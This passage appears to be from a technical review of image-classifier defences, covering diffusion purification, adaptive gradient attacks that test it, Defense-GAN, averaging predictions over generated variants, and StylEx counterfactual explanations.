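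Nie and colleagues prove two results about this trade-off. Adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily more alike, and the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with the noise. For a CIFAR-10 picture after 100 steps, the first of these terms is already more than 26, while the attack contributes at most 3.5. This bound therefore allows purification to move the image much further than the attack did.

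*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports experiments in which purifiers rarely restored the original input after an attack. They mostly smoothed the perturbation into a consistent direction, and diffusion purifiers made substantial, structured changes even to clean images.

These changes reduce accuracy on clean images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores about 95%, while DiffPure's classifier scored 89.0% with 100 steps of noise and 91.0% with 75. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 scored 67.8% after purification, compared with about 76% normally. These losses of 4 to 8 points are larger than most losses from reconstruction without an attack, probably because DiffPure is designed to destroy detail.

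The following comparison shows how faithful reconstruction conflicts with removing the attack. The classifier decides whether a face in CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, wears glasses:

| How the purifier rebuilds the face | Accuracy on clean faces | Accuracy on attacked faces |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (NVAE) | 99.43% | 0.00% |
| GAN inversion by optimisation | 97.76% | 10.80% |
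| GAN inversion by encoder and optimisation | 99.37% | 26.37% |
| GAN inversion by encoder only | 93.95% | 75.00% |
| DiffPure, 500 steps of noise | 93.77% | 90.63% |

The autoencoder's reconstructions are almost perfect for this task, but they also preserve the attack. DiffPure removes far more, because after 500 steps the mixture weights are only 0.28 for the original image and 0.96 for the noise.

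However, the diffusion result doesn't rule out that DiffPure often removes the glasses along with the attack. Only about 6.5% of the faces in CelebA wear glasses. If the share in this test is similar, a classifier that always predicts "no glasses" would score about 93.5%, with or without an attack. Separate accuracies for faces with and without glasses would show whether DiffPure often removes the glasses.

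*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found the same conflict in GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers its output towards the input. Without this guidance, accuracy was 87.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 38.4% on attacked ones. Guidance by structural similarity raised accuracy on clean images to 93.8% but lowered it on attacked images to 6.9%.

### What stronger attacks revealed

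Purification works very well against an attacker who does not know about it. Nie and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier until its accuracy fell to 0%. Purifying the attacked pictures raised accuracy to 89.6%, about the same as on clean pictures. This fits the earlier account, in which a small perturbation is harmful only because it is precisely aligned with the classifier's gradient.

An attacker who knows about the purifier can align the perturbation with the gradient of the whole system, including the purifier. This gradient is difficult to compute because a diffusion model runs many times per image, and storing every step takes too much memory. A common shortcut, BPDA, computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this works fairly well for blurring or JPEG compression but poorly for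 diffusion, which alters the image too much. The comparison on glasses used BPDA, so it probably overstates DiffPure's robustness relative to purifiers that reconstruct the image more faithfully.

Nie and colleagues used a better approximation, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 70.6% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Lee and Kim imitated the denoising with fewer steps so that they could compute its gradient directly, and averaged it over 20 random runs. This reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when the same kind of attack used the older gradients. GDMP's accuracy fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%.

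Later work mostly confirms that early tests were too weak:

- *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a weaker diffusion purifier with nine steps. Its outputs for a single input differed visibly, and this variation alone could cause mistakes on pictures the classifier otherwise labelled correctly.
- *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a way to compute the exact gradient without needing more memory for each additional purification step.
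- *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion models.
- *TARO* (2026) re-examined CLIPure, a purifier that optimises each image before classification. CLIPure had seemed robust because the attack's gradient omitted part of that optimisation, and not because its purified images were invariant to the attack. The paper adds that this does not make all such defences ineffective.

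Purification can weaken an already robust classifier. Lee and Kim placed a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained network, and the network's accuracy under attack fell from 69.0% to 58.2% with 100 steps of noise and to 53.0% with 200. Nie and colleagues had reported that the two defences worked better together, but their attack used the weaker gradients. The network was trained to resist small perturbations of ordinary pictures, and that robustness may not extend to the larger changes a purifier makes.

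### Is naturalness a defence?

Joshi and colleagues connect their question about naturalness to Defense-GAN and describe their attack as its converse. Defense-GAN replaces an input with the nearest image its generator can produce, on the assumption that such images are safe to classify. Their attack searches a generator's outputs for one that the classifier misclassifies.

If the defender and the attacker use the same generator G, the defence has no effect on a successful attack. Suppose the attacked image is G(z') for some code z'. The defence looks for the code whose image is closest to the input, and z' gives a distance of zero, so a perfect search would return the attacked image unchanged. An imperfect search might return a slightly different image, but any protection this gave would be accidental.

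A defender using a different generator would alter the image somewhat, which might correct the classifier's mistake if the margin is small. The last denoising steps can reverse an attack made with a diffusion editor, as we saw earlier. But a good purifier should preserve glasses and the shape of a nose, because in most pictures these are genuine. Noise strong enough to remove glasses added by an attacker would also remove real ones. Colour edits are another problem because DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, according to Nie and colleagues.

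Requiring an attacker's images to look natural therefore rules out most pixel noise, but it is not a strong defence. Joshi and colleagues' most successful edits fooled a gender classifier on nearly every face, and a generative model produced all of those images. They did not run their edited faces through Defense-GAN and DiffPure, and doing so would still be useful.

### Averaging predictions over generated variants

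A generative model can also provide extra views of a photograph. Chai and colleagues inverted each photograph, changed part of its code at random, and generated up to 31 variants. On faces, the most reliable changes were to the part of the code that mainly controls colour. They then averaged the classifier's scores s over the variants:

combined scores = (1 − α) · s(x) + α · (average of s over the variants)

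The weight α sets how much influence the variants have relative to the original, from none at α = 0 to all of it at α = 1. It was chosen on separate validation images. For smiling faces, an intermediate weight gave the highest accuracy.

The need for this weight is evidence that the classifier's scores were not fully invariant to reconstruction. Suppose reconstruction lowers every variant's margin by 2. Averaging more variants cancels the random differences between them but not this shared drop. Giving the variants a total weight of α = 0.25 limits the drop in the combined margin to 0.5. A shared drop would also fit the finding that accuracy stopped improving after about 16 variants.

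The gains on faces were small. Variants raised accuracy by an average of 0.07 percentage points across 40 attributes, or by 0.13 when combined with ordinary crops and colour changes. The combined method raised gender accuracy from 97.31% to 97.65%, a difference of about ten of the 2,824 test faces. It lowered accuracy for hats, which the generator reconstructs poorly, and for black hair, probably because the variants changed its colour. Leaving out the variants of poorly reconstructed faces worked no better than adjusting α alone.

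For cars, the training of the classifier mattered more than the variants:

| How the three types of car were classified | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One crop of the photograph | 95.8% |
| Several crops | 96.6% |
| Several crops and generated variants | 96.9% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on generated images | 97.9% |

Of the 1,049 test cars, the variants led to about three more being classified correctly than crops alone, and fine-tuning led to about ten more. On average, half of the fine-tuning batches contained generated images, so the classifier could learn to handle the generator's errors. However, a classifier trained on slightly rotated photographs did a little better without any generated images, so extra variety in training may explain part of the gain.

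Cats were harder to classify because there were 12 breeds to tell apart. Adding variants at test time did not help a classifier trained only on photographs. Training with perturbed reconstructions raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 92.3% to 93.2%, or about five more correct out of 600 test cats. Adding variants at test time then raised it only to 93.3%, so nearly all of the benefit came from training.

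Averaging also helps with purification, where the errors are partly random. Lee and Kim purified each CIFAR-10 picture 40 times with 200 steps of noise and combined the predictions. Accuracy on clean pictures was 8.2 points higher than with a single run, while accuracy under attack stayed about the same. A single reconstruction must therefore have changed the predicted labels of many clean pictures by chance, and averaging recovered them.

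Chai and colleagues also tested their method on attacked faces. Reconstruction alone recovered much of the accuracy that three common attacks had removed, and averaging over variants improved it further for two of them. But these attacks were designed against the classifier alone. In the comparison on glasses, Nie and colleagues tested the same inversion method (encoder and optimisation) with an attack that accounted for the reconstruction, and accuracy was only 26.4%. Reconstruction also lowered accuracy on faces with ordinary random noise, because the inversion did not find a close match for the noisy image.

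### Explaining a classifier with edited images

A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. If a plant classifier calls a leaf diseased, for example, the explanation might be a picture of the same leaf without its brown spots. Reconstruction error is a more serious problem here than in averaging, because the explanation is meant to show what the classifier responds to.

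Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) introduced StylEx in *Explaining in Style*. They trained an encoder and a StyleGAN2 generator to reconstruct images while keeping the classifier they wanted to explain fixed. Besides the usual terms for realism and similarity, the training loss penalises differences between the classifier's probabilities for the original and the reconstruction. After training, StylEx changes the generator's internal controls one at a time and selects those that most affect the classifier's output. A user can then see how each one changes the picture.

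The classifier term is needed because an ordinary generator is trained without the classifier, so it may leave out a detail that takes up few pixels but decides the label. If it smooths away the brown spots, none of its controls will add or remove them, and the explanation will have to use something else, such as the leaf's colour. The user would then conclude that the classifier relies on colour when it mainly relies on spots.

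A second problem is that reconstruction error can be mistaken for the effect of an edit, even if the generator has the right controls. Suppose the classifier gives a 95% probability of disease for the photograph, 60% for its reconstruction and 40% after an edit makes the leaf greener. Someone who compares the photograph with the edited picture would attribute the whole drop of 55 percentage points to the greener colour, although the edit caused only 20 points and reconstruction caused 35. A classifier term reduces this error by keeping the probabilities for the photograph and its reconstruction close together.

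The term constrains only the classifier's output, not the visible content, so a generator could satisfy it by removing the spots and adding a faint pattern that the classifier also classifies as disease. Cycle-consistent editors do something similar when they hide the details of a face. The realism and similarity terms make this less likely but do not rule it out. A second, independently trained classifier could be used to test for it, because it would probably respond less to a pattern fitted to the first.

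The other option is to check the reconstructions after training, as Kumar and colleagues did with chest X-rays in PRISM. This does not train the generator to produce stable predictions, but it also does not correct a generator that fails the check.

StylEx adapts a generator to one classifier, while Chai's fine-tuning and the retrained version of Defense-GAN adapt a classifier to one generator. Predictions in these systems are stable partly because of that training, so their stability is weak evidence about the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, who trained their classifier only on photographs and mostly used other researchers' ready-made editors.
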